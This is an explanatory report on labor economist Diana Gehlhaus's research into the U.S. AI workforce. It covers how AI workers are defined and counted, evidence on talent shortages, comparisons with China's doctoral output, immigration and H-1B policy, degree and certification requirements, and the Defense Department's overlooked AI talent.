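# Diana Gehlhaus on Talent in the U.S.-China AI Competition

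## What does Diana Gehlhaus say about talent and AI leadership?

Diana Gehlhaus is a labor economist who studies what jobs AI workers in the United States hold, how they got them, and whether the country will have enough of these workers. American policymakers treat AI as a competition with China and focus much of their attention on advanced chips and a few star researchers. Gehlhaus argues that the United States also needs a much broader, largely home-grown AI workforce, and that it will not get one without a policy designed to build it.

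She made most of that argument at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that studies technology and national security. CSET names talent, data and computational power among the foundations of AI. Its *Workforce* line of research covers the supply of and demand for AI workers in the United States and China, with particular attention to people who work in national security.

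Gehlhaus came to CSET from the RAND Corporation, where she earned a doctorate in policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Before RAND, she was an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a policy analyst at the U.S. Export-Import Bank and an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, according to CSET's page *Diana Gehlhaus*. She later served, under an agreement with CSET, as senior advisor for talent in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. CSET now lists her as an alumna. By July 2024 she was giving talks for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit on technology and American competitiveness. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chairs it.

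### How strong is the claim?

Gehlhaus made her case most concisely in an October 2021 op-ed for The Hill, *To lead in AI, the US needs a dedicated workforce policy*. She wrote that taking the lead in talent requires an adequate supply across the whole AI workforce and secure domestic talent pipelines, as well as the best people. These pipelines are the schooling, training and hiring that turn students and other workers into AI workers. She called the matter urgent, and as much a national security issue as an educational one.

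The op-ed's argument has three steps: leading in AI involves leading in AI talent, leading in talent takes breadth, and breadth requires dedicated policy. Nearly all of the op-ed concerns the last two steps. It covers the first only in a phrase, calling the race to lead in AI "by extension" a race for talent. The headline is therefore slightly stronger than the text, where the key sentence is that the United States "can't lead in AI talent" without such policies.

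Her other writing follows the same pattern. In the Council on Foreign Relations post *Why States Need an AI Education Agenda*, she warned that states put U.S. leadership at risk by neglecting AI education, and that the country would fail to meet its future demand for AI talent. The stated aim of her research agenda, *Staying Ahead* (2021), is to keep the American "competitive advantage in AI talent". In the brief *The U.S. AI Workforce* (2021), she and Santiago Mutis came closer to a claim about AI itself, writing that access to the right talent is "critical" to a competitive edge. CSET's abstract for that brief uses the strongest wording, "of paramount importance".

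Even "paramount" doesn't compare talent with anything else, and none of these texts ranks talent above compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) or data. Her slides for the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable* (2024) don't either. They open with a line from Schmidt that "the answer is people", but he was talking about solving problems and driving social change, not comparing people with chips. In March 2025 Gehlhaus appeared on an SCSP podcast, *Talent with Ryan Carpenter and Diana Gehlhaus*, about the organization's *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent*. The memo aims to build the talent pipeline "necessary" for technological leadership, but talent can be necessary without being the most important factor. A reader who concludes that Gehlhaus puts talent first is drawing an inference.

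One diagram in Gehlhaus's brief with Mutis places data, algorithms and compute (the three parts of what CSET calls the AI triad) inside the design stage of an AI product, and shows teams of workers across the whole process. This suggests that people put the computing power to use, so talent and compute look more like complements than rivals.

Gehlhaus objects to narrow ideas of who counts as AI talent. The op-ed criticizes Stanford University's AI Index for concentrating on top computer scientists, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised Congress and the president, for falling back on science and engineering education in general. But in *To Get Better at AI, Get Better at Finding AI Talent*, an op-ed for Defense One, she also asked each armed service to do more for its "AI rock stars".

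Why AI should need a workforce policy of its own, apart from existing policy on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), is the subject of *U.S. AI Workforce* (2021), the report behind the Hill op-ed. Gehlhaus wrote it with Luke Koslosky, Kayla Goode and Claire Perkins. They gave five reasons:

- AI is unique among emerging technologies, and its safe adoption is critical to the economy and to national security.
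- The AI workforce includes nontechnical people.
- AI education takes in bias, governance and ethics, which STEM courses leave out.
- AI literacy, the ability to use AI and judge its results without building it, will matter as much to competitiveness as basic literacy.
- Schools have no agreed definition of AI education, so states feel little urgency about it.

The first reason, that AI is unique, is the weakest. The report asserts it in one sentence, and on a 2024 slide Gehlhaus lists as a question whether AI is the same as other "GPTs", presumably economists' term for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity.

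### Who counts as an AI worker?

The case for breadth depends on how Gehlhaus and Mutis define the AI workforce. They include an occupation if it has people qualified to work in AI or on an AI development team, or people with the knowledge, skills and abilities to work on an AI product "with minor training". They call AI a "team sport" and divide the workforce into four groups. Their headcounts come from the Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey.

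| Group | What its members do | Example jobs | Workers, 2018 | Share of U.S. employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | Work on AI now, or could move straight into it | Computer scientist, software developer | 4.76 million | 3.0% |
| Technical Team 2 | Have related skills and could fill technical roles, perhaps after a little training | Electrical engineer, medical scientist | 3.01 million | 1.9% |
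| Product Team | Complement the technical staff in developing the product | Product manager, legal compliance officer | 4.35 million | 2.8% |
| Commercial Team | Help an organization scale, market or buy AI | Sales engineer, purchasing agent | 1.91 million | 1.2% |

The total is 14 million. Gehlhaus and colleagues gave the same round figure for 2019, about 9 percent of U.S. employment.

To draw up the list, Gehlhaus and Mutis searched O*NET, a Labor Department database that describes the tasks of every occupation, for keywords, some specific ("machine learning") and some very general ("data", "test"). They then read through the matches by hand and asked whether each occupation fitted a role on an AI team or, if not, whether its members could take on such a role after minor training. When they were unsure from the tasks alone, they looked at the job titles that the Census Bureau files under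 the occupation. They selected 54 occupations.

The definition depends heavily on what counts as "minor training." Gehlhaus and Mutis's examples of people who could move into AI work include aircraft mechanics, who could build or repair AI-enabled machines, and managers of health services, who could oversee the development of medical AI. Musicians and retail salespeople don't qualify. Pay also varies widely within the pool. Software developers earned an average of about $112,000 in 2018, while graphic designers, whom the definition also includes, earned about $43,000, less than the average American worker.

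The method counts whole occupations, so the 14 million includes every software developer in the country, even those who have never worked with an AI system. Gehlhaus and Mutis wanted to count the total pool of possible talent, and they acknowledged that nobody could estimate exactly what share of each occupation was actively working in AI. They left out people who only use AI.

They counted this way because occupation codes, unlike counts drawn from LinkedIn, connect to decades of federal statistics on pay, education and demographics, and because a wide count can find people whom a narrow one misses. Government was among the top five employers in all four groups, so Gehlhaus and Mutis suggested that federal agencies might already employ AI talent but have it working on something else. CSET and the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, took up the idea in a September 2021 brief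 on the Defense Department. Drawing on 31 interviews and an analysis of personnel data, they argued that the department had a "hidden cadre" of AI experts and should make better use of them before lamenting that it could not outbid private firms.

In the October 2021 report, Gehlhaus and colleagues pointed out that the AI workforce had grown 21 percent between 2015 and 2019, compared with 6 percent for all employment, and argued that such a large and fast-growing part of the workforce needs its own policy. But the growth was in the employment of software developers, engineers, project managers and purchasing agents, whether or not they worked on AI, so neither the size of this workforce nor its growth shows how much AI work there was to do.

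### Is the definition too wide?

CSET has since changed its definition. Koslosky, Gehlhaus's co-author on the 2021 recommendations, explained the change for CSET in April 2026. He wrote that counting by occupation includes whole job categories in which only some people develop AI, and misses AI development in occupations classified as non-AI. The official categories also lag behind the technology. But he said the older method gives the most comprehensive view of potential supply. The new definition covers only roles that directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems, so it includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator.

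In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) estimate how many people in the U.S. work in AI development. They and other experts labeled about a thousand job postings by hand, used these to write rules that labeled 50,000 more, and trained a classifier on the result. They ran the classifier on about 485 million U.S. postings from January 2010 to February 2026. For each occupation, they then multiplied the share of postings for AI development by the number of people employed. This gave an estimate of 519,000 AI development workers as of March 2026, or 0.3 percent of U.S. employment. Even among data scientist postings, only 52 percent were for AI development.

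The older definition, applied to the same source of data, gives nearly 28 million workers, more than fifty times the narrow estimate of 519,000. This doesn't mean that Gehlhaus's 14 million has doubled, because her figure comes from a Census survey, while the 2026 figures come from worker profiles that a private company, Lightcast, collects mostly online. The narrow estimate relies on the assumption that an occupation's current workers resemble its job postings, which nobody has tested directly for AI roles, and Rathinam and Kinoshita checked their classifier against only 108 postings. The estimate might therefore be off by a good deal, but such errors could hardly explain a fifty-fold difference, which comes almost entirely from the definition.

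For the number of people who build AI today, 519,000 is the better figure, and Gehlhaus and Mutis never offered 14 million as an answer to that question. But a pool of potential workers helps a country compete only if people in it move into AI work when employers want them, and the 2021 brief has no evidence on how many do, how long it takes or what it costs. They used written descriptions of tasks to judge who would need only "minor training." One of Gehlhaus's 2024 slides cites Census Bureau figures showing that only 28 percent of workers with a STEM education were in a STEM job in 2019. She presents this as a leak in the pipeline that policy should plug. It is also a reason for some caution about the 14 million, because it suggests that even a degree in a field is a poor guide to where people end up working.

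### Three goals for policy

Gehlhaus and colleagues set three goals in the October 2021 report:

1. Increase the supply of American AI doctorates, and make the field more diverse.
2. Sustain and diversify the supply of technical workers without doctorates.
3. Provide AI literacy for everyone, starting in school.

Of these goals, only the one for other technical workers really depends on the idea of a wide pool of 14 million. The goal for doctorates would be the same under the narrow definition, since it is based on signs that demand for computer research scientists exceeded supply. The goal for AI literacy is based on the expectation that nearly everyone will work with AI, not on how many people build it.

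The goals are also narrower than the definition. The Product and Commercial Teams make up about 6.3 million of the 14 million, or 45 percent, but the only goal that covers them is AI literacy for everyone. None of the goals is to increase their number, probably because Gehlhaus and colleagues found no shortage of project management specialists or user experience designers.

Their first recommendation was better coordination. They counted 16 federal agencies with STEM education programs and cited a Congressional Research Service study that found between 105 and 254 such programs, depending on what is counted. They wanted a new White House office for AI education and training to manage the federal money for AI, publish a searchable guide to what each state offers, and bring the states together to compare results. They also proposed tax credits for employers who train AI workers, new scholarships,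 and routes into AI jobs that do not require a four-year degree. They conceded that the federal government has limited power over schools, which the states mostly run.

That is why Gehlhaus addressed the Council on Foreign Relations post to the states. She asked each state to set up an AI education committee, publish an agenda, and request federal money for what it could not afford. She wanted AI education to begin in elementary and middle school, before pupils make career decisions. Early lessons would cover bias, data privacy and responsible use, and technical material would follow in high school alongside computer science. She answered the complaint that the school day is already full by saying that teachers could use AI within existing courses to connect the digital, data and financial literacy that schools already have to cover. CSET explained the literacy goal when it announced a discussion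 with Gehlhaus and others, saying that competitiveness and security will rely on both experts who develop advanced systems and baseline proficiency in the wider workforce.

By 2024, the proposals had become more ambitious. Gehlhaus's slides for the National Academies present SCSP's plan to make every classroom from kindergarten through college "AI-enabled" by 2030, and a proposal for a national commission on AI and the future of work. The commission would first assess how AI will redefine "STEM". The slides also suggest that "high-skill" and "job" may need new definitions.

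## Should the United States train its AI workers or recruit them abroad?

In 2021, Congress and its advisers were proposing to expand the AI workforce, assuming that the country was short of AI workers. Little data existed to show whether it was, or which workers it lacked. Gehlhaus and Ilya Rahkovsky, both then at CSET, studied the question in *The U.S. AI Workforce: Labor Market Dynamics* (2021). According to a summary by CSET's Dewey Murdick, they used employment records from the Census Bureau, projections from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and data from LinkedIn and the job-postings firm Burning Glass.

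An unfilled vacancy is poor evidence of a shortage, because the employer may be offering too little. Economists therefore look at employment and pay together. When demand for an occupation rises, employment grows and pay need not rise much if newcomers can enter easily, but if entry takes years, pay climbs because employers have to compete for the people already in it. Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky treat very strong growth in both employment and pay as a sign that demand exceeded supply in an occupation with high barriers to entry.

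Gehlhaus summarized the results for five occupations in *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, an op-ed for The Hill:

- **Computer and information research scientists:** a likely gap. Employment and wages grew extremely fast from 2015 to 2019, and the job requires years of advanced training.
- **Software developers, and mathematicians, statisticians and data scientists:** high demand, but students had responded. Computer science and engineering were the fastest-growing undergraduate majors from 2015 to 2018 and added more than 200,000 new graduates.
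- **Project management specialists and user experience designers:** no evidence of a gap.

Gehlhaus wrote that education pipelines for developers and data scientists had "responded as designed". She and her colleagues called the same evidence "mixed" in their October 2021 recommendations, a few months after the study. "Mixed" seems more accurate, because a rise in graduates shows that supply was growing but not that it had caught up with demand, and some universities could not meet the demand for computer science courses. The ten companies working on AI that Gehlhaus and colleagues interviewed had no trouble hiring developers and data scientists in general, but they struggled to find "exceptional" developers, and top researchers with doctorates were much harder to recruit. Ten interviews can't represent all employers, but they suggest that scarcity depends on ability as well as occupation.

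The one occupation with a likely gap had 29,142 people in 2024, according to Data USA's *Computer and information research scientists*. That is roughly one in 500 of the 14 million whom Gehlhaus counts as the AI workforce. The Census Bureau's public survey file covers only about 1 percent of the population, so growth rates for such a small group are based on a few hundred responses. Some AI researchers also work under other titles, such as software developer. The finding is plausible, but it is weak evidence for a claim about the whole AI workforce.

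Gehlhaus also distinguished a skills shortage from a local one. In a skills shortage, too few people have the skill, often because it takes a long time to learn. In a local shortage, a particular employer or region can't attract workers who exist elsewhere. The employer may pay less than the market, offer little chance of promotion, hire badly or ask for unusually specific experience. Workers may also not want to live in the region, or may need a state license to work there. More graduates or visas would do little for an employer that can't attract workers because it pays too little.

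### A different answer for each occupation

These findings support different policies for different kinds of workers. For top researchers, Gehlhaus wanted both more scholarships for graduate students and simpler immigration for leading AI talent. For developers and data scientists, she wanted to maintain the domestic pipeline, for instance by encouraging AI companies to help state workforce boards and universities prepare students. For nontechnical workers, who come from many backgrounds, she prioritized AI literacy.

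The October 2021 report leans further toward training. Its goal for researchers with doctorates is to "grow, cultivate, and attract" them, but none of its recommendations concerns immigration. Gehlhaus and colleagues proposed fellowships for American doctoral students that would compete with private-sector salaries, because money was part of the reason so few Americans pursued AI doctorates. They expected the extra graduates to ease the shortage of computer science professors too. They also asked for a National Academies study of whether doctoral programs were turning away qualified Americans for lack of places. Fellowships would achieve little if the number of professors was what limited enrollment.

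They suggested undergraduate scholarships that cover living costs as well as tuition. For schools, they wanted federal grants for AI laboratories, internet access for children who receive free lunches, and AI lessons in rural and low-income districts. They would give all teachers training and a national library of peer-reviewed materials instead of recruiting a new corps of specialist teachers. The White House office they proposed would coordinate this work. One of their models was Gwinnett County, Georgia, which was building AI into core subjects at five schools and assigning pupils by address rather than aptitude.

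Gehlhaus and colleagues labeled the doctoral fellowships "medium-term" and most of the school measures "long-term", so by their own account neither would quickly relieve a shortage of researchers.

### How does China train its AI workers?

China can order its schools and universities to teach AI, while the United States mostly has to persuade its own. *AI Education in China and the United States* (Peterson, Goode and Gehlhaus, 2021) reported that the Chinese education ministry revised its high school requirements in January 2018 to include AI in a compulsory technology course. The ministry then approved 345 universities to offer a standardized AI major: 35 in 2019, 180 in 2020 and 130 in 2021. In the United States, only 47 percent of public high schools taught computer science. The share was 89 percent in Arkansas and 19 percent in Minnesota.

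The number of approvals measures how fast the ministry moved but not how many competent graduates it got. The major takes four years, so even students who started in 2019 would not have finished until 2023. Peterson and colleagues warned that universities might produce "shoddy" courses to join an "AI gold rush", and that poor rural schools lacked equipment and trained teachers. They thought American states had more freedom to experiment, but needed to evaluate the experiments and spread the successful ones. They also saw an American advantage in attracting foreign students, since 91 percent of top Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

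Both countries have since done more to teach AI. President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, created a White House task force and a national AI challenge for students, and told federal agencies to favor AI in teacher training and apprenticeships. This resembles the coordination that Gehlhaus and colleagues wanted, but most of their recommendations were for Congress to provide funding, which an executive order can't do. In September 2025, Beijing's city government began requiring primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year, which guarantees pupils little more than an introduction.

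### Did the forecast of Chinese doctorates come true?

Gehlhaus and five coauthors wrote the best-known forecast in this comparison. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that Chinese universities would award 77,179 STEM doctorates in 2025, against 39,959 in the United States. In China, about 93 of every 100 students who entered a STEM doctoral program had graduated six years later, and the projection applied that rate to the 83,134 who entered in 2019. The United States publishes no equivalent count of entrants, so Gehlhaus and her coauthors assumed that graduates would increase by 2.85 percent a year, the recent growth rate of new enrollments.

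China has probably exceeded the forecast. Its official education bulletin, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), reports 112,900 doctoral graduates in all fields but gives no STEM total. If the STEM share was about 79 percent, as in 2019, about 89,000 of them were in STEM.

U.S. universities awarded 45,929 science and engineering doctorates in 2024, the latest year available, according to *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency. That total includes psychology, which made up 7 percent of all U.S. doctorates, and the social sciences, which made up 9 percent, according to *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Without those fields, about 36,600 remain.

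| STEM doctorates, including health sciences | Projected in 2021 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 77,179 | about 89,000 |
| United States, 2024 | 38,852 | about 36,600 |
| U.S. citizens and permanent residents only, 2024 | 22,612 | about 20,600 |

The American estimates come from a different survey than the projections, so the small shortfall may not be real. The gap with China is too large for the change of survey to explain. Zwetsloot and colleagues expected China to award nearly twice as many STEM doctorates as the United States, and more than three times as many as Americans would earn. The ratios now look closer to 2.4 and 4.3. Chinese universities admitted 201,600 doctoral students in all fields in 2025, so their output will probably keep rising.

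Whether the United States or China produced more STEM doctorates used to depend on the definition of STEM. With the social sciences included, the United States was still ahead in 2019, with 43,398 doctorates to China's 41,890. It has since lost that lead too. According to NCSES's 2026 international comparison, China awarded 53,000 in 2022 and the United States awarded 45,000 in 2023.

The totals for STEM doctorates are good evidence that China can train researchers on a large scale, but weak evidence of how many AI researchers it has. Most STEM doctorates are in fields such as biology, chemistry and engineering, and only about 5 percent of American doctorates are in computer science. Quality also varies, although Zwetsloot and colleagues found that about 45 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates came from the country's 42 most elite universities. Some studies they cited suggest that most Chinese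 doctoral graduates do little or no research in their jobs, but fewer than half of American ones do research either. In October 2024, academics warned in Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* that rapid growth could leave more graduates struggling to find work.

### What kind of AI workers did Chinese employers want?

Degree counts also don't measure employers' demand for workers. Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues (2022) tried to measure it in *China's AI Workforce*. With AMPLYFI, a British machine learning company, they collected 6.8 million job postings from four Chinese job boards in the first half of 2021 and classified them by the same occupations that CSET used for the United States. About 955,000 postings, or 14 percent, were for technical workers. Employers asked for a bachelor's degree in about 53 percent of these, and most of the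 AI-related positions were junior.

Even in Technical Team 1, the group of occupations closest to AI, only 10 percent of postings contained an AI keyword such as "machine learning". Of those postings, 17 percent required a graduate degree, compared with 4 percent for the group as a whole. Employers hiring specifically for AI were much more likely to want advanced training, which is similar to what the American evidence suggests.

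Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues warned against using the data for most direct comparisons with the United States, because the Chinese job boards were not representative in the same way as American sources. Their review of Chinese reports still suggests that China, too, could have a surplus of graduates and a shortage of particular skills at the same time. China's labor ministry claimed in 2020 that the country was short of more than five million AI workers, yet new graduates, half of whom had studied STEM, often struggled to find well-paid jobs.

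### Is immigration faster than schooling?

The strongest argument for recruitment is speed. A new fellowship takes about six years to produce its first doctorates, and a new elementary school course takes far longer. An experienced foreign researcher can start work as soon as the visa comes through. Recruitment also uses training that another country has paid for, and may deprive a competitor of the researcher.

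American universities already do much of the recruiting. In 2024, temporary visa holders earned 61 percent of U.S. doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to NCSES, and only 1,103 went to citizens and permanent residents. Replacing the foreign graduates would require about two and a half times as many American ones. The fellowships Gehlhaus proposed might eventually produce some of that increase, but nothing suggests they could do so in a few years. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) therefore proposes faster green cards for foreign STEM graduates, particularly in computer science and engineering.

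Foreign graduates have usually wanted to stay. Zwetsloot and colleagues cited evidence that at least 75 percent of STEM doctoral graduates from abroad remained in the United States for ten years or more. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. These researchers had established careers, so the figure doesn't show whether today's students will come or stay.

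Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any American affiliation. One company can't represent the whole Chinese industry, but DeepSeek's success is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States can stay ahead by attracting China's best students, since many of the company's researchers never left. This Chinese example better supports Gehlhaus's view that a country needs a strong talent pipeline of its own.

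One argument for limiting immigration is that it protects workers already in the country. If employers can hire abroad, they have less reason to raise pay or train Americans, and lower pay may discourage Americans from spending years on a doctorate. The Trump administration made a version of this argument in September 2025, when it required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers. The proclamation that imposed the payment, initially for one year, cited 6.1 percent unemployment among recent computer science graduates.

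Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky's results give this argument some support. Computer occupations receive most H-1B visas, and the study found no clear shortage of software developers. But the same results suggest that a flat fee is a poor tool, because employers pay as much for an ordinary programmer as for a scarce researcher. According to Data USA, computer and information research scientists earned an average of $138,599 in 2024, so the fee equals almost nine months' pay. A large AI company could afford that for a top researcher, but a university or a start-up might not be able to. Immigration officials later exempted people already in the United States who change from another visa to an H-1B. The exemption covers many foreign graduates of American universities, the group with the best record of staying, so employers pay the fee mainly when they recruit from abroad.

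Meanwhile, computer science enrollment at American universities has recently fallen among both undergraduates and graduate students. Press reports link the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Visa policy may also have played a role at the graduate level, where many students come from abroad, but enrollment totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

The decline supports Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky's finding that students respond to the job market, since students now see fewer jobs for new programmers. It also exposes a weakness in relying on that response. Students choose a major years before they start work, so a bad year for junior programmers can leave fewer people prepared for a doctorate much later, even if researchers remain scarce throughout. This makes Gehlhaus's case for doctoral fellowships stronger than it was in 2021, but weakens her case for expanding the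 supply of ordinary technical workers. It also makes foreign researchers harder to replace.

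## Does AI work require an elite or four-year degree?

Fellowships and scholarships only help people who go to university. Gehlhaus also wants routes into AI jobs for people who don't, and she thinks employers exclude many of them. In her 2021 op-ed for The Hill, she wrote that a four-year degree "shouldn't be a gatekeeper for AI jobs when not all jobs need one."

Gehlhaus objects to employers who ask for a degree when the job doesn't require it. This is separate from her complaint about policymakers, who in her view often talk about AI talent as if it meant only top computer scientists with doctorates. Policymakers could count many more kinds of workers as AI talent, and all of those workers might still need a bachelor's degree. Nor does she think the country has too many people with doctorates, since the same op-ed calls for more Americans with them.

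### How many AI workers lack a degree?

Most people in the AI workforce, as Gehlhaus defines it, have at least a bachelor's degree. But Gehlhaus and colleagues reported in their October 2021 recommendations that 44 percent of the Product Team and one-third of the Commercial Team, the two nontechnical groups, don't have one. That is about 2.5 million people, based on 2018 headcounts.

These figures show that people can work as project managers or purchasing agents without a degree. They are weak evidence about building AI, because most of these 2.5 million people probably don't work on it. In CSET's newer and narrower count, Rathinam and Kinoshita found that four technical occupations (data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers) made up nearly 45 percent of job postings for AI development. The figures also describe people who already have jobs. Some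 may have started before employers asked for a degree, so a newcomer with the same education might not get an interview.

### What do employers ask for?

Roughly 80 percent of AI-related job postings from 2010 to 2019 required a four-year degree, according to CSET's *U.S. Demand for AI Related Talent*. The mix of education levels employers wanted hardly changed over the decade.

Certifications could in principle replace the degree, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft promoted their own as a substitute. To find out whether employers wanted them, Gehlhaus and Pancorbo (2021), in *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, searched 56 million U.S. postings for AI occupations from 2010 to 2020. They deliberately used broad keywords, including "data", "engineer" and "Microsoft", but found a matching certification in only 2.5 percent of postings. The share requesting AI certifications must be lower, because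 the most common matches were long-established Microsoft IT certifications and the licenses that states require of some engineers. None of the most requested certifications was specifically about AI. At Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix, Google and Microsoft, the share of postings with a match was 1.5 percent, and it didn't rise as these companies offered more of their own certifications.

Gehlhaus and Pancorbo acknowledged that a certification might still help an applicant when the job posting doesn't mention it, or help an employee move to another team. They thought the people who benefited most probably already had a degree or a related job.

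Gehlhaus and colleagues interviewed ten companies working on AI, and all ten stressed a four-year degree as a minimum requirement. Many considered certifications relevant, but none reported using them to hire AI workers, and several said there was no clear standard for which ones were good enough.

Ten interviews could easily miss exceptions. If one in ten AI employers hired people based on certifications, a random sample of ten would include none of these employers about a third of the time. Interviews are better at revealing employers' reasons, in this case that they can't judge the quality of certifications. That would help explain why so few postings ask for them.

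Project management is an exception. In more than 10 percent of Product Team postings, employers asked for a project management certification, most often the Project Management Professional, which people can earn without a four-year degree. Employers evidently accept a certification when they understand what it certifies. But candidates without a degree need relevant work experience before they can take the exam, so the certification is of little help to someone looking for a first job.

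AI certifications have become much more popular since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Revelio Labs' *Are AI certifications worth it* reports that nearly 30 percent of all certifications were in AI by 2026, about 20 times the earlier share. These figures count the certifications workers earn and don't measure whether employers accept them. Employers may have changed their minds since 2020, when Gehlhaus and Pancorbo's data end. But educators and researchers told Government Technology, for *AI Drives Demand for Credential Programs in Higher Ed*, that the value of these programs still depends on their relevance to the workplace and on measurable career outcomes.

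### Would Gehlhaus's remedies work?

Gehlhaus and colleagues wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry to develop standards for AI certifications. Certification programs could then seek accreditation, as colleges do. The tax credits they proposed for employer training would also cover partnerships with community colleges that led to AI hires. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, would write criteria for AI jobs based on certifications and portfolios of work. Gehlhaus and colleagues hoped other employers would follow the government's example.

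The NIST standards would address employers' stated reason for ignoring certifications. The tax credits would address a different problem, since most of the ten companies offered no training or incentives for learning AI skills. But some of the money would probably pay for training that companies would have provided anyway.

Dropping a degree requirement may change little by itself. *Skills-Based Hiring* (2024), a Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School report by Matt Sigelman, Joseph Fuller and Alex Martin, examines large American firms that dropped the requirement for some roles. In those roles, the share of new hires without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. Some firms did hire differently, but many changed only the job advertisement. This suggests that new federal hiring criteria would achieve less than Gehlhaus hoped, unless managers also had other evidence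 of ability that they trusted.

Community colleges are the obvious place to train people who don't attend a four-year university. They had about 6.6 million students in for-credit courses in fall 2020, according to New America's *Community Colleges Can Expand Pathways To Artificial Intelligence Jobs*. But Gehlhaus and Koslosky found in *Training Tomorrow's AI Workforce* (2022) that these colleges awarded virtually no degrees or certificates in AI itself in 2020. Over the previous decade, the number of associate's degrees had stagnated or fallen in computer and information science and in engineering technologies, the two most promising technical fields. Uncertain funding, low completion rates and trouble recruiting teachers made it harder for the colleges to train AI workers.

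Gehlhaus and Koslosky proposed short certificates that students could combine over time, federal grants for partnerships between colleges and industry, and agreements that let students transfer to four-year universities. The transfer agreements are particularly useful because students can still go on to earn a bachelor's degree if employers keep insisting on one.

Some colleges have since built applied AI programs. Their organizers want to show that such programs can be credible to employers, according to *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce* in Issues in Science and Technology. One student quoted there got an AI job annotating data and evaluating language models, but one student's success doesn't show how most students will fare.

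### Did the Pentagon overlook its own AI workers?

In *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) based their case for a "hidden cadre" at the Defense Department partly on interviews with 31 experts, including 12 from the Army, nine from the Air Force and only one from the Space Force. Everyone they asked agreed that the department had more AI talent than it realized. But they found these experts partly through contacts and referrals, so the agreement is weak evidence.

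They also picked out 12 civilian occupations that were likely to include AI workers. These employed about 157,000 people in 2020, roughly 20 percent of the department's civilian workforce, up from 140,000 in 2016. No comparable public data existed for people in uniform. Like the 14 million for the whole country, the 157,000 includes everyone in the chosen occupations, such as contracting, purchasing and IT management. The number of computer scientists, whose work is closer to AI, grew by 29 percent in those four years, but they were a small group.

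The evidence on why the department overlooked people is stronger. The department had no occupation code for AI, so managers found experts by word of mouth or searched for certain degrees and career fields. The Navy, for example, used advanced degrees in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, as its closest proxy for AI expertise. These methods could easily miss a self-taught programmer in a supply job.

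Some of the armed services were trying other methods. The Air Force was introducing a test that treated programming like a foreign language, with extra pay for proficiency and a code in the person's record. The Army identified a "data workforce" of about 27,000 by scanning résumés, personnel files and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also partnered with Austin Community College to teach service members to code. But people whom the Army sent to Carnegie Mellon University for AI training didn't know whether they would use it after their first assignment.

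Congress's auditors at GAO confirmed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workers or the positions that needed AI skills. They didn't confirm that it had plenty of talent, and the department can't know whether it has enough until it can count its AI workers.

Gehlhaus and two of her coauthors returned to the subject in *DOD's Emerging Digital Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and Rotner, 2023), which drew on more than 25 interviews in 16 military organizations in late 2022. They found some progress, such as websites where officers could list their digital skills. But they also found that the Marine Corps had paused its plans for an AI career field for over two years, and that few organizations used the data scientist job category that the federal government created in 2021. The services still disagreed about what terms such as "data" and "digital"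 meant.

Better records wouldn't stop technical workers from leaving the Defense Department. Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan (2023), in *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, used LinkedIn profiles to trace about 12 million technical jobs that began between 1998 and 2021. More than 75 percent of the moves between the department and other sectors were out of the department. Its share of new technical jobs fell from 3 percent in 2002–2005 to 0.9 percent in 2018–2021, while the six big technology companies' share rose from 1.9 to 8.2 percent.

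The number of departures partly reflects how military careers work. A recruit who joins straight from high school and later takes a software job counts as a departure but never as an arrival, because the data track moves between jobs. About a quarter of those who left for another sector went to defense contractors, where the department could still benefit from their skills. Even so, the study weakens the case for relying on the hidden workforce alone, and the department needs to recruit as well, though it has good reason to search its own ranks first.

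Only about 20 percent of the department's technical workers had degrees from ranked universities, compared with more than 60 percent at the big technology companies. Gehlhaus and colleagues called rankings an imperfect measure of quality and didn't count the military academies as ranked. The comparison mainly shows that the companies prefer graduates of well-known universities, though some of them promote certifications as an alternative to a degree.

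### Do a few exceptional researchers matter most?

If a handful of people produce most breakthroughs, a country might gain more by concentrating on them than by training millions. Many technology companies believe something similar about programmers. The idea of the "10X" engineer, who is ten times as productive as an average colleague, goes back to a 1968 study that found large differences in the software that engineers wrote. Bill Gates put the ratio between a great programmer and an average one at 10,000 to one. Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan thought companies probably competed hardest for such people, but their evidence was largely how companies hire and promote, which doesn't establish that the companies' beliefs are right.

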